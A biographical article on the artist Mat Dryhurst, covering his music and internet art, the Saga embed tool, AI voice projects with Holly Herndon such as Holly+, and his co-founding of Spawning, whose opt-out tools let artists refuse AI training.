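# Mat Dryhurst: career from music and internet art to co-founding Spawning

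## Early career: record labels, internet art and the Saga publishing tool

Mat Dryhurst (born 1984) is a British artist and musician who lives in Berlin and runs a studio with the composer Holly Herndon. He is an Accelerator Fellow at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to LAS Art Foundation's *Mat Dryhurst*, and often advises on AI policy and copyright. Much of his work, with and without AI, concerns the terms on which others may use what an artist puts online.

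The main stages of Dryhurst's career are below. Most of the dates after 2015 come from the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Mat Dryhurst*, and the date of Holly+ comes from Engadin Art Talks' *Mat Dryhurst*.

- About 2002: starts working with independent record labels, at 18
- 2008: settles in Oakland, California
- 2012: writes "net concrete", software that makes music out of web browsing
- 2014: begins a graduate programme at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA)
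- 2015: makes the radio play MUSTER, releases the publishing tool Saga and co-produces Herndon's album *Platform*
- 2019: co-produces Herndon's album *Proto*
- 2021: launches Holly+, an AI version of Herndon's voice, with Herndon
- 2022: co-founds Spawning, which recorded creators' wishes about AI training
- 2024: publishes the book *All Media is Training Data* with Herndon
- 2026: presents the exhibition *Strange Rules* in Venice

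The later entries use three terms. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its training data are those examples, such as images, recordings or text. A protocol is a shared set of technical or social rules for how people or programs deal with one another, such as the rules for sending email or queuing at a bus stop. In an interview with Meier in *Who Shapes Culture?*, Dryhurst argues that artists should think more like protocol designers and less like image makers. Saga, which contained no AI, was an early attempt to work this way.

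### From Crass to the Bay Area

In a 2015 interview with Martin, *Mat Dryhurst*, Dryhurst said of his first label job, "I started out working for Crass." Crass was an English anarchist punk band that released records through its own label. It broke up in 1984, the year Dryhurst was born, so he more likely worked for Southern Records, the London company that distributed the Crass catalogue. Smith (2017), in *EX.351 Mat Dryhurst*, names Southern among the labels Dryhurst had worked with, but neither interview links Southern to his job for Crass.

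He took mostly organisational ideas from that scene. In *An interview with Mat Dryhurst* (2015), he told the online arts magazine AQNB that the old do-it-yourself culture was about infrastructure, with people setting up their own channels and networks and holding one another accountable for their behaviour. He thought it would be a mistake to copy the culture's style without its infrastructure and accountability.

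Dryhurst was working in Berlin when SoundCloud, the audio-hosting company, set up there and began trying to attract electronic musicians. From 2008 he lived in Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, and entered the technology business more or less by accident. He told Sutherland, in *Data Sagacity and Site-Specificity*, that a project-management job turned into a product-management job, which taught him that the hidden parts of a system determine much of what people can do with the visible parts. He and Herndon also worked at Gray Area, a San Francisco non-profit that The Brooklyn Rail (2024) describes as a cultural incubator focused on new technologies. By Smith's account, they used it to get the city's artists and technology people talking to each other.

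As an artist, Dryhurst worked with PAN, the Berlin label that Bill Kouligas founded. Martin credits Dryhurst with solo records on the label, and he also gave a lecture-performance for it called *Dispatch*. At UCLA, from 2014, he met teachers and students who believed that art should not do anything practical. This baffled him, and the same argument came up again with Saga.

### Music from browsers, talks from Facebook

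Dryhurst created Net concrete after Kouligas invited him to present something at a PAN festival in New York, when he had what he called "a pretty punishing day job". To show that he was too overworked to make art, he wrote a program that sampled whatever he was doing online and made music from it. The program was a patch, a small program for the audio software Max, and its name plays on *musique concrète*, music composed with recordings of everyday sound. Herndon, who used it on her track "Chorus", told Ceci Moss in 2014 that it "samples and smashes content from your browser". Dryhurst has dated it to "around 2011" and to 2012, and Herndon tied it to the *Dispatch* performance, which she placed a summer or so later.

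Herndon also explained the theory behind it to Moss. She argued that a musician is now as likely to earn nothing from a song as from a tweet or a video, so nobody has grounds for ranking the song first. In her view, understanding an artist means following everything the artist posts over time, as a single long composition. The inference is loose, since two things can both earn nothing and still differ in every other respect, but it explains why Dryhurst would treat a browser log as raw material for a record.

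That record was to be *White Hat*, named after hackers who break into systems to show the owners their weaknesses. In January 2015 he described it to AQNB as a transparent collation of what he had recorded since 2012, including himself singing into a phone and ranting at his music software. It seems never to have come out. That November he told Martin that he had assembled a record from the browsing material, listened to it, decided that Herndon's *Platform* had already presented that sound, and "canned it". He didn't give the title, but the description fits *White Hat* and nothing else he had announced.

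Around 2012 he also started speaking in public, and used the same method on his audiences. Before a talk he would check the event's Facebook page to see who planned to come, and build his argument around them. He quoted people in the room and sampled material they had posted, all of it already public. At Berghain, the Berlin nightclub, he used a huge projection to congratulate one audience member on a job they had got that morning. Dryhurst told AQNB that people share such things freely and then dislike seeing them on a wall. He expected that within 15 years performance spaces would recognise everyone who walked in.

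A performance in San Francisco in April 2012, with Herndon and the philosopher Reza Negarestani, used the audience's equipment instead of their data. It involved the phones in people's pockets, laptops among the seats, and stage photographers who triggered sounds as they worked (Dzuverovic, 2016, *Holly Herndon*).

For *Anonymonth*, a 2014 project with the Berlin festival Transmediale, Dryhurst asked people to contribute their unfiltered thoughts. Too few did, but he told AQNB that a more candid culture was still inevitable.

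MUSTER (2015), a radio play for the German national broadcaster Deutschlandradio Kultur, took the method furthest. ZKM's *Mat Dryhurst* (2015) describes it as "derived entirely from data mining the listenership". Dryhurst did the mining slowly, by hand. He researched who was likely to listen, looked closely at the people who had clicked "Attending" on the Facebook page, and wrote the story and music in response to what he found. He also presented the experiment at UCLA to people who did not know what he had done, and surveyed them afterwards. Most said that something had felt familiar but they couldn't place it. In one case, he told Martin, the Chinese restaurant in the story was the one opposite the listener's old high school. He gave no numbers, so the evidence for this effect is anecdotal. His contract kept him from posting MUSTER online, and after the broadcast, he said, "it just disappeared".

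A shorter companion piece, *Mine*, did go online. Tiny Mix Tapes' *Mat Dryhurst* quotes him explaining that people had to do the research because algorithms could not yet make this sort of connection between facts about a person, and that the difference would matter "as a line of defense in an impending AI war". That defence has not lasted, because current language models make such connections easily.

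None of these audiences had agreed to take part, although Dryhurst's later work is largely about consent. He justified the approach as white-hat, arguing that companies were already doing the same thing to people quietly, and that an artist who did it openly would at least let them notice.

### The quarrel with platforms

Dryhurst's complaint about platforms is based on the same imbalance. YouTube knows every page where a video appears and a good deal about who is watching, and it uses this information to choose advertisements. It does not give those tools to the people who make the videos, and Dryhurst wanted artists to have them.

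Dryhurst was also bothered by who made money from creative work. Saga's introductory text opened with the claim that work "is currently being exploited online", and Martin asked him who was exploiting whom. He answered that a number of companies had built empires on free labour, and that they considered and paid for the creative work last. In Fallow Media's *Tools In Our Hands*, he argued that plenty of people earn money from independent music but the musicians see little of it, and that anyone who profits from a release should at least share the profit with the person who made it. He thought SoundCloud had provided a good service, but he objected that any company that stores everybody's music must eventually find a way to make money, and that a small scene that helped it grow will then have no say.

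He also disliked that every track on SoundCloud sat in the same player, regardless of who had made it or who it was for. Independent labels had once built their own distribution system in opposition to the major labels, and he wanted an online equivalent, where one label's releases would look and behave nothing like another's.

Dryhurst was still not an ally of the large rights holders. He told Martin that companies that own master recordings and want to "lock down the Internet" were not his concern, and that he did not want to use a network that anyone controlled so tightly. He cared about where and how people shared his work and who made money from it, not how many people shared it.

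This position is harder to hold than it sounds, because a tool that lets a musician pull a song from a blog will also let a major label do so. Dryhurst knew this, and predicted to Sutherland that product placement in a Beyoncé video would one day vary with where the video appeared. He argued that corporations would have these powers anyway, and he preferred a world in which ordinary artists had them too.

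### How Saga worked

Dryhurst released version 1.0 of Saga in late October 2015, with an essay in *aCCeSsions*, a journal at Bard College. Matdryhurst and fawadrashid's *Saga*, the code on the software-sharing site GitHub, includes an installation guide.

1. The artist installs Saga on a web server of their own and uploads a package that holds the work (a video, say) and the page that presents it.
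2. Someone else posts the work on their site as an embed, which is a frame on one web page that shows material stored on another server. YouTube players on blogs work this way. The file stays with the artist.
3. A history page in the artist's control panel lists each posting, with the time and an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet.
4. To change the work in one place, the artist clicks a pencil icon beside that entry. Saga makes a separate folder for that embed alone, and whatever the artist does to the folder shows up on that site and nowhere else.

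The fourth step was the new one. With an ordinary embed, a change to the original appears on every site that embeds it. With Saga, a musician could put a slogan over a video on a corporate site and leave the same video unchanged on personal blogs, as FACT's *Saga is an embeddable platform that could change how artists display their work online* (2015) explained. Vice's *Saga Is An Exciting New Piece Of Software Fighting Artist Exploitation* gave the example of a musician writing a reply across the player when a journalist cited a song to support a claim the musician rejected. Impose Magazine reported that the artist could also block a site or charge it for continuing to show the work. The installation guide describes no way of taking payment, so charging presumably meant covering up the work until the site paid.

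Dryhurst thought Saga filled a gap in the law. An intellectual-property lawyer had told him that US law treated an embed as a window onto the artist's own site, not as a copy, so the artist had no grounds for objecting to where it appeared. But because the embed displayed the artist's own site, the artist could use Saga to change what it showed. This worked only while other sites used embeds. Dryhurst complained that Facebook stored its own copies of the videos people posted there, which artists couldn't change from their own servers.

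As an example of the bargains he had in mind, Dryhurst told Martin that she could show one of his tracks on her website until it reached 10,000 plays, and then it should disappear. Saga could do much of this in 2015. Dryhurst would host the track on his server, Martin would embed it, and the history page would show him that she had. Once he judged that it had reached 10,000 plays, he would open her embed and remove the track. Her readers would then see an empty frame, or perhaps a film of cattle grazing, which was one of his suggestions at the launch. However, someone had to watch the count and make the change, and nothing bound either of them to the deal, so Dryhurst could remove the track after 400 plays.

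To automate this, Dryhurst looked to smart contracts, programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that carry out an agreement's terms automatically when its conditions are met. He had Ethereum in mind, which had started running only that summer, and Saga did not connect to it. A simple script on the artist's server could have counted plays and swapped the file, so the automation did not strictly need a blockchain. A smart contract would prevent either side from quietly altering the terms, but it would still rely on a count of the plays, and only the artist would have a counter. Dryhurst expected the model to become standard within five to ten years, but that period ended in 2025 and most online music still reaches listeners on a platform's terms.

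He also imagined simpler deals. A magazine might pay for the right to show a work unaltered for a year, or show it for free and let the artist control that part of the page.

### Faults, objections and what became of it

Dryhurst acknowledged that changing every embed of a widely shared work would take hours, and he agreed with critics that Saga in its current form "can't scale". But he said he wasn't recommending that artists change every embed. They could respond in one place and ignore the rest, and he thought having that choice was what mattered.

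Privacy was the more serious problem. Dryhurst had worked on privacy with a group in San Francisco some years before, but he told Martin he had now built a thing "that's tracking every IP address", which collected far more than even its developers needed. Some of his friends disliked any online tracking. For version two, he planned to withhold the location of a work from the artist until it had reached a set number of plays there. This would have hidden casual fans, such as a teenager with a small Tumblr page, while still showing the artist that a work had appeared in a busy magazine. The server would still have had to count plays at each location to know when they reached the threshold.

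Saga was also buggy on phones. It worked poorly on Facebook too, though this was partly deliberate. Dryhurst was building a feature that would turn Saga links on Facebook into a picture explaining why people shouldn't look at things on Facebook. He accepted that artists would lose some of their audience, but doubted they would lose as much as they feared.

Other people objected to the idea itself. Chandler McWilliams, who taught at UCLA, pointed out that an artist who can edit a work everywhere can also take back what they said in it. Sutherland worried about the press, since a review of a video loses much of its value as a record if the video can change afterwards. Ian Maleney, who conducted the Fallow Media interview, described a listener who returns to a song after years because of what it meant to them and finds a different song. Dryhurst replied that songs had always changed before recording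 fixed them, and that nobody had to alter anything. He also proposed a public history of versions, so that a viewer could see where a work had been and how it had changed in response. This would have met the first two objections fairly well, but it does less for Maleney's listener, who can look up the old version but doesn't own it.

Saga was also laborious to use. An artist needed a server and a database and had to work with configuration files. The guide gave the same administrator password, 123, for every new installation. Dryhurst wanted to make Saga as easy to use as SoundCloud, but he told Fallow Media that it was a side project he struggled to find time for between the jobs that paid his bills.

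Version two does not seem to have appeared. Another GitHub user's copy of the code has 25 commits and no packaged release, and its FAQ section contains only the word "TODO". In April 2017, Smith still described Dryhurst as building Saga, as well as advising the streaming co-operative Resonate. The Institute for Ethics in AI's 2026 profile of him covers Holly+ and Spawning but not Saga.

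## Music and AI voices with Holly Herndon

Dryhurst and Herndon began making music together in what he calls a "tiny apartment in San Francisco". He was working on net concrete in one room while she wrote for voice in the other, and they noticed that the two sounds went well together. Until then, Herndon had made albums and toured by herself. In *Interview with Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst* (Garrett, 2018), Dryhurst says the first results were "Chorus" and "Home". Most of the music that followed also came out under her name, so his part in it is easy to miss.

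Dryhurst and Herndon shared credit for a few early projects. In 2013 they made an exhibit called *K回IRO* and designed sound for Sonic Movement, a research project at the Swedish company Semcon. Electric cars are so quiet that pedestrians may not notice them, so the pair turned one into a musical instrument that made warning sounds and responded to its surroundings. They showed it as an installation at the Frankfurt Motor Show. "Recruit" (2015), an 11-minute track for the British menswear line Cottweiler, combines outdoor recordings with Herndon's processed voice. The credits don't specify who did what.

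### *Platform* and the question of credit

The label 4AD released Holly Herndon's album *Platform* in May 2015. Dryhurst co-produced it, and his browser-sampling software is part of its sound. Other contributors included the artist Spencer Longo, the Dutch design studio Metahaven and Claire Tolan of Tactical Tech, a Berlin non-profit.

Dryhurst and Herndon wanted people to know that a group had made the album. Dryhurst told Garrett that most art at a high level is collaborative, and that art history has left out many people's contributions to give the market a simpler story. Herndon found that the music business still wanted a story about her face, and that some journalists were reluctant to write about anyone else involved. She called releasing the record under her own name a "problematic professional necessity", and compared it to the Trojan Horse because listeners who came for one recognisable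 musician would discover all the others.

This seems to have worked best at concerts, where the audience could see the others. In May 2016 Herndon, Dryhurst and the performer Colin Self supported Radiohead at seven shows in Amsterdam, Paris and London. Herndon told Garrett that their shows always responded to the location through images or sound, a milder form of Dryhurst's performances with audience data. After the shows, people would seek out different members of the group, some to discuss the music and others cryptocurrency.

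The track "DAO" on *Platform* is named, only as a metaphor, after the decentralised autonomous organisation, a kind of group that runs itself partly through a blockchain. Herndon made the track from outtakes of the soprano Amanda DeBoer, who had sung in an earlier piece from a separate location while the audience heard her voice move around the room. Dryhurst, who had already looked to blockchains for Saga, was more interested in actual DAOs. He told Garrett that after their next album, he and Herndon would start a studio to develop blockchain projects.

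### Spawn and *Proto*

For that next album, *Proto* (2019), Dryhurst, Herndon and the programmer Jules LaPlace built a singing model they named Spawn. It was a neural network, a model made of many simple units joined by connections whose strength training adjusts. Spawn ran on an upgraded gaming PC, which suited the job because the graphics processors that draw video games are also good at the arithmetic neural networks need.

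Spawn learned mostly from recordings of Herndon singing. Dryhurst and others added their voices to give it a wider range. Some of the training data came from public performances that Dryhurst and Herndon called training ceremonies, where they and the singers they had recruited sang in call and response, with one person singing a phrase and the others answering.

Given enough examples of a voice, Spawn could produce new sounds with the same timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note. One of the first sounds it produced became the basis of "Birth", the album's 74-second opening track. "Godmother", made with the electronic producer Jlin, credits Spawn as a featured performer. Two other tracks, "Canaan" and "Evening Shades", have "Live Training" in their titles and include some of Spawn's training.

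Dryhurst and Herndon share the production credit for *Proto*. They called Spawn their "AI baby", which makes it sound more independent than it was, since people chose its training material and what went on the record. The album averaged 82 out of 100 across 18 reviews on Metacritic.

### How Holly+ worked

In July 2021, Dryhurst and Herndon launched Holly+, which was open to anyone with a web browser, whereas Spawn was a tool for one group of musicians. They made the first version of Holly+ with Never Before Heard Sounds, a New York studio that builds AI tools for musicians. Herndon explained the official part of the procedure, which starts at step 4, on the Holly+ auction site.

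1. A user uploads a recording, which can contain several notes at once. It might be a song, a drum loop or someone humming.
2. The model keeps the pitches and rhythms of the recording and replaces its sound with textures and timbres learned from several hours of Herndon's isolated vocals.
3. A few minutes later, the user gets back a version in Herndon's voice.
4. A user who wants official approval submits the finished work to the Holly+ DAO, whose members vote on it.
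5. If they approve, the DAO issues the work as a non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain entry that records who owns a particular digital item, and auctions it.

Herndon reported 1,000 conversions within an hour of the launch, according to VICE's *Holly Herndon Deepfaked Herself Into a ‘Digital Twin’*.

Later versions of Holly+ could sing from a written score or convert a performer's voice live. The singer Maria Arnal and the vocal duo Tarta Relena first performed with the live version at the Sónar festival in Barcelona in 2021. For a 2022 cover of Dolly Parton's "Jolene", Holly+ generated the whole vocal, including the breaths, from a reharmonised score, and Ryan Norris played guitar.

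Three parties shared the auction profits. If a track made $1,000, the person who submitted it got $500, the DAO's treasury got $400 to pay for new tools, and Herndon got $100 for the use of her likeness. If the buyer later resold it for $2,000, a 10% royalty would bring in another $200, split in the same proportions. Dryhurst had no separate share. The first items for sale were two voice models, one of Herndon speaking and one of her singing.

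### Who controlled the voice

Members of a DAO vote on decisions with blockchain tokens, and smart contracts carry out some of its rules. Voting power usually depends on how many tokens a member holds, so one large holder can outvote many small ones. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* examines the resulting conflicts of interest. The Holly+ DAO didn't sell its tokens to the public. Herndon gave them to collectors of her art, friends and family, and artists she had chosen to work with the voice. By 2022, hundreds of people held tokens, according to Ars Electronica's *STARTS Prize Exhibition*.

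The DAO's real power was to decide which works were official. Anyone could make something offensive in Herndon's voice, but she could disown it by pointing out that the DAO had never approved it, although this only helps with listeners who check for approval.

Its control over commercial use was less clear. VICE reported that nobody could use Holly+ works commercially without permission. But Herndon told artists on the auction site that they could still release the work they submitted on an album or a streaming service, and that crediting Holly+ was optional. Artists who didn't care about official status therefore had little reason to wait for the vote.

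Holly+ won a Grand Prize in the 2022 STARTS Prize, a European award for work that combines art and technology. In STARTS Prize's *Holly+*, the jury named both Herndon and Dryhurst and wrote that the project's co-operative economic model could have "deep implications" for power over copyright in the music industry, though it has not had them so far. By the time of the prize, artists had sold 70 works made with Holly+. In October 2024 Dryhurst told Bauman (2024), in *Mat Dryhurst on Becoming Infinite*, that "we didn't really make any money from it" and that without Ethereum's ready-made smart contracts the project would have cost too much to attempt.

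It is unclear whether the DAO still operates. Dryhurst spoke of it to Bauman as a past experiment, but the auction site still lists its first season of sales as under way. Neither he nor Herndon seems to have announced that it has closed.

The most detailed criticism of Holly+ comes from Cotton and Tatar (2023), two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In *Caring Trouble and Musical AI*, they examined the project using feminist work on technology and data ethics. Using public information, they asked what the makers had shown and what they had hidden. They approved of the project's basis in consent, because Herndon had chosen to share her own voice, but they had objections, mainly about control.

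- Herndon and Never Before Heard Sounds had already made the important decisions about how the model worked. The DAO's members could vote on finished works but not on how the model developed, so Herndon had not fully decentralised it.
- Herndon had picked the voters, which favoured people with money, connections or artistic standing.
- The names of the voters were not public, and neither was the code. It was also unclear whether Herndon had recorded the training data for this purpose or reused old recordings.
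- Herndon wanted the DAO to protect her voice after her death. But in 100 years no member will remember her, and members who profit from sales may approve whatever sells.

Herndon had already answered the second objection. She told VICE in 2021 that voters needed to "understand who I am and what I represent". That August she told Sosnovskaya (2021), in *Holly Herndon for One for All*, that she wanted a trusted group who would care how people used the voice when she was no longer around. This is a good reason to choose the voters, because if anyone could buy votes, someone who disliked Herndon could buy many. But choosing them means conceding the point about decentralisation, since a group that one person selects works more like a board of trustees.

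Herndon's account of the profits weakens the last objection. Cotton and Tatar assume that members shared the profits, and VICE also reported that 40% went to them, but Herndon said on the auction site that this money would go into the treasury to pay for new tools. Members therefore had much less personal reason to approve uses that were profitable but insulting. The problem of the distant future remains, but it also applies to the usual alternative of leaving the rights to relatives.

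Cotton and Tatar's point about the voters' names is harder to answer, because without knowing who held the tokens, outsiders couldn't tell whether hundreds of people or a handful controlled the voice.

Their paper also shows that the Trojan Horse was still far from working. It describes Holly+ as the work of one artist and one company, and doesn't mention Dryhurst.

### The model as the artwork

Dryhurst told Bauman that his own focus had been on "coordination, social scenes, values and value", which drew him to cryptocurrency early on. He and Herndon use the term protocol art for art whose material is the rules and systems that shape culture. By this definition, Holly+ consists of a model, its training data and the permissions for using Herndon's voice, and the songs are only one part of what it produces. The idea grew out of Saga, which also set terms for other people's use of a work. Both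 artists present the projects as joint work, so Dryhurst's focus on coordination doesn't mean that he handled the rules while Herndon handled the music.

They applied the idea to pictures in *xhairymutantx*, a commission for the 2024 Whitney Biennial in New York. In an earlier series of portraits, *Classified* (2021), they had used AI to find out what public datasets contained about Herndon's appearance. For the Biennial, they trained an image model on pictures of her that they chose themselves. Visitors to the Whitney Museum's website could type a description and get a new image based on her likeness, and the museum hung several large prints. Dryhurst told Bauman that it was often hard to explain that the artwork was the model and the rules for using it.

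### *The Call*

Dryhurst and Herndon returned to group singing in *The Call*, at the Serpentine gallery in London in autumn 2024. They worked with choirs whose recordings became training data for a choral model. In a room called *The Oratory*, visitors could sing and hear the model respond. *The Hearth* was an organ-like instrument powered by the fans that cool graphics processors. The show had no screens because Dryhurst thought most people associated AI art with images on screens.

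The two had studied old chained libraries in England, where places of worship kept books secured to the shelves, and Dryhurst told Bauman that people might treat training data with similar reverence. He finds something noble in giving work to the public domain, where anyone can build on it, but thinks people should consent to this. The two aims can conflict, since a singer who gives a recording to everyone can't later object to how one person uses it.

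Dryhurst and Herndon put consent first in *The Call*. The Serpentine's Future Art Ecosystems team arranged for the choirs to own their voices, and the two artists, like anyone else, had to negotiate to use them. Herndon told Art Basel that the broader problem was how to bring together people whose similar data could be very valuable when combined. One amateur singer's recording is worth little to an AI developer, so singers can bargain better as a group. One way to do this is through a data trust, in which someone manages data on behalf of the people it came from.

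Ownership protects singers most before training begins. They can refuse permission for a new model, but removing a recording's influence from a model already trained on it is difficult. The first agreement therefore matters more than it would for an ordinary recording, which a singer can withdraw.

Ars Electronica (2025) gave *The Call* one of 12 honorary mentions in its Digital Musics & Sound Art category and this time credited Herndon and Dryhurst equally.

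### *Starmirror*

The next exhibition, *Starmirror*, collected training data from its visitors. It ran at the KW Institute for Contemporary Art in Berlin from 31 October 2025 to 18 January 2026, then moved to K21 in Düsseldorf. Visitors sang in guided groups and contributed to what Mackay, in *Artificial Means Human-made*, calls a public choral dataset. Herndon told Bauman, in *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst on Artificial Psychedelia*, that unlike the Serpentine show, the exhibition also had a software agent to lead and coordinate the audience.

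The music came from a songbook that Dryhurst and Herndon based on *Ordo virtutum*, a twelfth-century play by the abbess Hildegard von Bingen in which a soul chooses between good and evil. On several Sundays in Düsseldorf, local choirs and a vocal ensemble led the public through the songbook, again in call and response, according to Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026).

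Dryhurst calls such places "read-write spaces". He told Meier that the space remembers what has happened in it, models train on those interactions, and "then the space sings back to you". In practice this took months. The Berlin recordings were added to the training data only after that exhibition closed, and the public first heard the resulting AI choir in Düsseldorf.

By Dryhurst's account, thousands of people visited in Berlin, thousands chose to take part, and they raised "two or three concerns". He concluded that people are much less hostile to AI than social media suggests, at least when someone explains it to them and invites them in. He gave no exact attendance figure and didn't mention a survey. People who object to AI training may have stayed at home or kept quiet, so hearing few concerns is weak evidence about the public in general. His account is better evidence that many people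 will give their voices to a model when they know they are doing so.

Dryhurst also argued that singing in a group protects privacy, because the voices blend and nobody reveals anything very personal. This is reasonable, but the blending would also make it hard for a visitor who later changed their mind to have their voice removed.

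## Co-founding Spawning: recording refusals of AI training

When Dryhurst and Herndon trained their own voice models, they could ask each singer for permission. By 2022, companies were training image models on billions of pictures from the web, mostly without asking their creators. Dryhurst co-founded Spawning to try to let artists refuse or agree to AI training on that scale.

Spawning launched on 14 September 2022. Input's *This couple is launching an organization to protect artists*, published that day, describes it as a partnership between Dryhurst, Herndon, and the founders of the software studio WolfBear, Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner. VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* names only Dryhurst and Herndon. In a 2026 interview, Coeval Magazine's *'Strange Rules' Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon at Palazzo Diedo Venice*, Dryhurst mentioned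 only Meyer. The launch-day list is probably the complete one.

Dryhurst seems to have worked mostly on Spawning's aims, public arguments and talks with AI companies. In the 2026 interview, he called Meyer "an elite machine learning developer" and said his own ability to develop software was limited, although he was describing their later work for exhibitions.

Spawning was free for artists to use. In May 2023 it raised $3 million from investors led by the venture capital firm True Ventures, according to the investor database Startup Intros. It would therefore eventually have to make money, a point Dryhurst had once made about SoundCloud.

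The founders use "spawning" to mean making new works from training data. In ArtReview's *AI Art and the Problem of Consent*, Dryhurst argued that this differs from sampling, because sampling combines fragments of older works, while a model can produce endless new ones in somebody's style. He blamed part of the problem on the design of the web. In the 1960s Ted Nelson had planned a publishing network with two-way links, so readers could trace anything back to its source. The web's links run one way, and people can republish a picture without any connection to its maker. Saga had kept that connection for embeds, but Spawning had to deal with pictures that had already lost it.

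Dryhurst did not want to protect every artist from imitation. "Rembrandt is dead," he told Input, and he was more concerned about living, mid-career artists with a distinctive style. He also did not want to build tools for copyright takedowns, which he doubted would work.

### One picture's route into a model

Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains how a picture posted on a website its artist doesn't own reaches a model. For example, a birdwatching blog might post a copy of a heron that an illustrator drew for a magazine.

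1. A crawler, a program that maps the web by following links, reads the blog's page and stores its code. The code contains the address of the heron file and perhaps a short description, but not the picture.
2. Someone making a dataset goes through an archive of these pages and copies out the image addresses. The non-profit LAION did this for LAION-5B, which lists about 5.8 billion image addresses with captions. The heron is now a row in a table, and no column records which page it came from.
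3. Months or years later, a developer runs a scraper, a program that downloads material from websites automatically and in bulk. It works down the list and fetches each file directly from the server that stores it.
4. The developer trains a model on the downloaded pictures.

Website owners have traditionally used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. This doesn't help the illustrator much, because the blog's owner controls the file. Even if the owner adds a refusal, it may come too late, because crawlers read robots.txt in step 1 but the scraper in step 3 usually doesn't. The scraper would still download the heron from the old list. Checking the file again for a billion addresses would add a lot of time and cost.

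Spawning's search site, Have I Been Trained, let the illustrator look for the heron in LAION-5B. Because LAION-5B lists the addresses of pictures and doesn't contain the pictures themselves, the site had to load each one from its address. Once the illustrator found the heron, they could opt it out of use as training data, for which permission is assumed unless someone refuses. Spawning's Do Not Train registry then recorded the refusal under the picture's address.

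The refusal had an effect only if the developer looked it up. Spawning offered a free software package, Data Diligence, that checked addresses against the registry in large batches just before the download in step 3, and also read other kinds of opt-out. If the illustrator refused in March and the developer downloaded the list in June, the software would skip the heron. The check took place at the download, although Spawning described it as happening at the time of training. A developer who had saved the heron in February could keep training on that copy unless they chose to check again.

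The registry also recorded web addresses, so a refusal for the blog's copy didn't automatically cover every other copy. Spawning promised that *ai.txt* would automatically opt out exact duplicates and that detection would improve later. A cropped copy of the heron image on another site would still have needed its own entry.

People used the search to find their own images in LAION-5B. In PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022), a photographer searched for one published picture and got a 97% match, then found others from the same shoot. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* reported that a woman using the name Lapine found a photograph of her face that a doctor had taken in 2013 for her medical file. She had signed a form that allowed its use only in that file. A match showed that LAION-5B listed a picture, but it didn't prove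 that any particular model was trained on it.

A German court in Hamburg later rejected the photographer Robert Kneschke's claim that LAION had infringed copyright by making its dataset, because EU law lets research organisations mine text and data without the owner's consent. But the court treated making a dataset, training a model on it and using the model as separate stages, which suited Spawning's approach. A different rule lets commercial developers mine works unless the owner has reserved that right in machine-readable form. Spawning therefore argued in *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* that a refusal should count when a developer trains a model, even if LAION had listed the picture lawfully. It admitted that the court had not proposed checking for refusals at that stage.

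### 80 million refusals

In December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, would respect opt-outs when it trained version 3. Artists had until 3 March 2023 to opt out.

In a statement in HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says*, Spawning gave the total as 78 million works. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reported 80 million. Just over 40,000 of these came from people using Have I Been Trained, and more than 79 million came through platforms such as ArtStation, where artists post portfolios, and large rights holders such as the stock-photo company Shutterstock.

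Individuals using the site therefore accounted for about one work in 2,000. Not all of the rest were excluded by an artist's choice. According to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*, the partner platforms either let artists opt out or excluded their images by default. The total is better evidence that Spawning could persuade a few companies than that millions of artists had used its tools.

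The opted-out works made up about 1.3% of LAION-5B, or 1.4% with the higher figure. The Decoder calculated a share of about 3% by comparing them with only the two billion or so images that Stable Diffusion used. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, sampled an older dataset called CC3M and found that over 25% of the images had an opt-out, according to Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance*.

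It is harder to establish whether Stability AI kept its promise. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, said the company saw no legal reason to honour the requests but was interested in how models trained on different data would compare. In written evidence to the US House of Representatives, Stability AI (2023) again said it "will honor" opt-outs in upcoming releases. Creative Commons, the non-profit known for its free copyright licences, reported that Stability AI had already started applying Spawning's signals to its training data.

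Stability AI probably used the registry to some extent. But nobody seems to have checked the training data for the finished Stable Diffusion 3 against the 80 million refusals, and an outsider can't reliably tell from a model's output which images it was trained on. The refusals also came too late for the earlier versions, which anyone could already download and keep.

Hugging Face instead used the registry to show developers which items in eligible datasets had an opt-out and how to remove them. These reports appeared beside the datasets, and developers still decided whether to remove the items.

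Dryhurst told Coeval Magazine in 2026 that the registry "was used by major companies", without naming any. Stability AI and Hugging Face could fit that description, but the largest developers preferred their own systems. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright* reviewed what AI companies told the US Copyright Office in 2023. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all accepted that they should respect opt-outs, at least voluntarily, but pointed to methods that covered only their own models. Artists would have to refuse each company separately, which Spawning wanted to make unnecessary.

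### Later tools

In May 2023 Spawning introduced ai.txt, a file for people who owned their websites. It looked much like robots.txt, but Spawning's software read it when a scraper tried to download a picture, so an owner could change their mind even after LAION had listed the picture's address. The file did not cover pictures posted on other people's sites. Few large sites seem to have adopted it. */ai.txt*, a count by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found the file at 4 of 502 publishers.

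The registry and ai.txt both relied on developers to co-operate. In October 2023, Spawning launched Kudurru, a network for blocking scrapers whether or not their operators agreed. Dryhurst claimed in July 2025, "We shut down global AI image training for 2 half-hour periods." HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025) repeated the claim without independent measurements. It is unlikely to be literally true, because blocking scrapers can interrupt downloads but can't stop developers from training on pictures they have already saved. Dryhurst made the claim when the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default, a similar measure with far greater reach.

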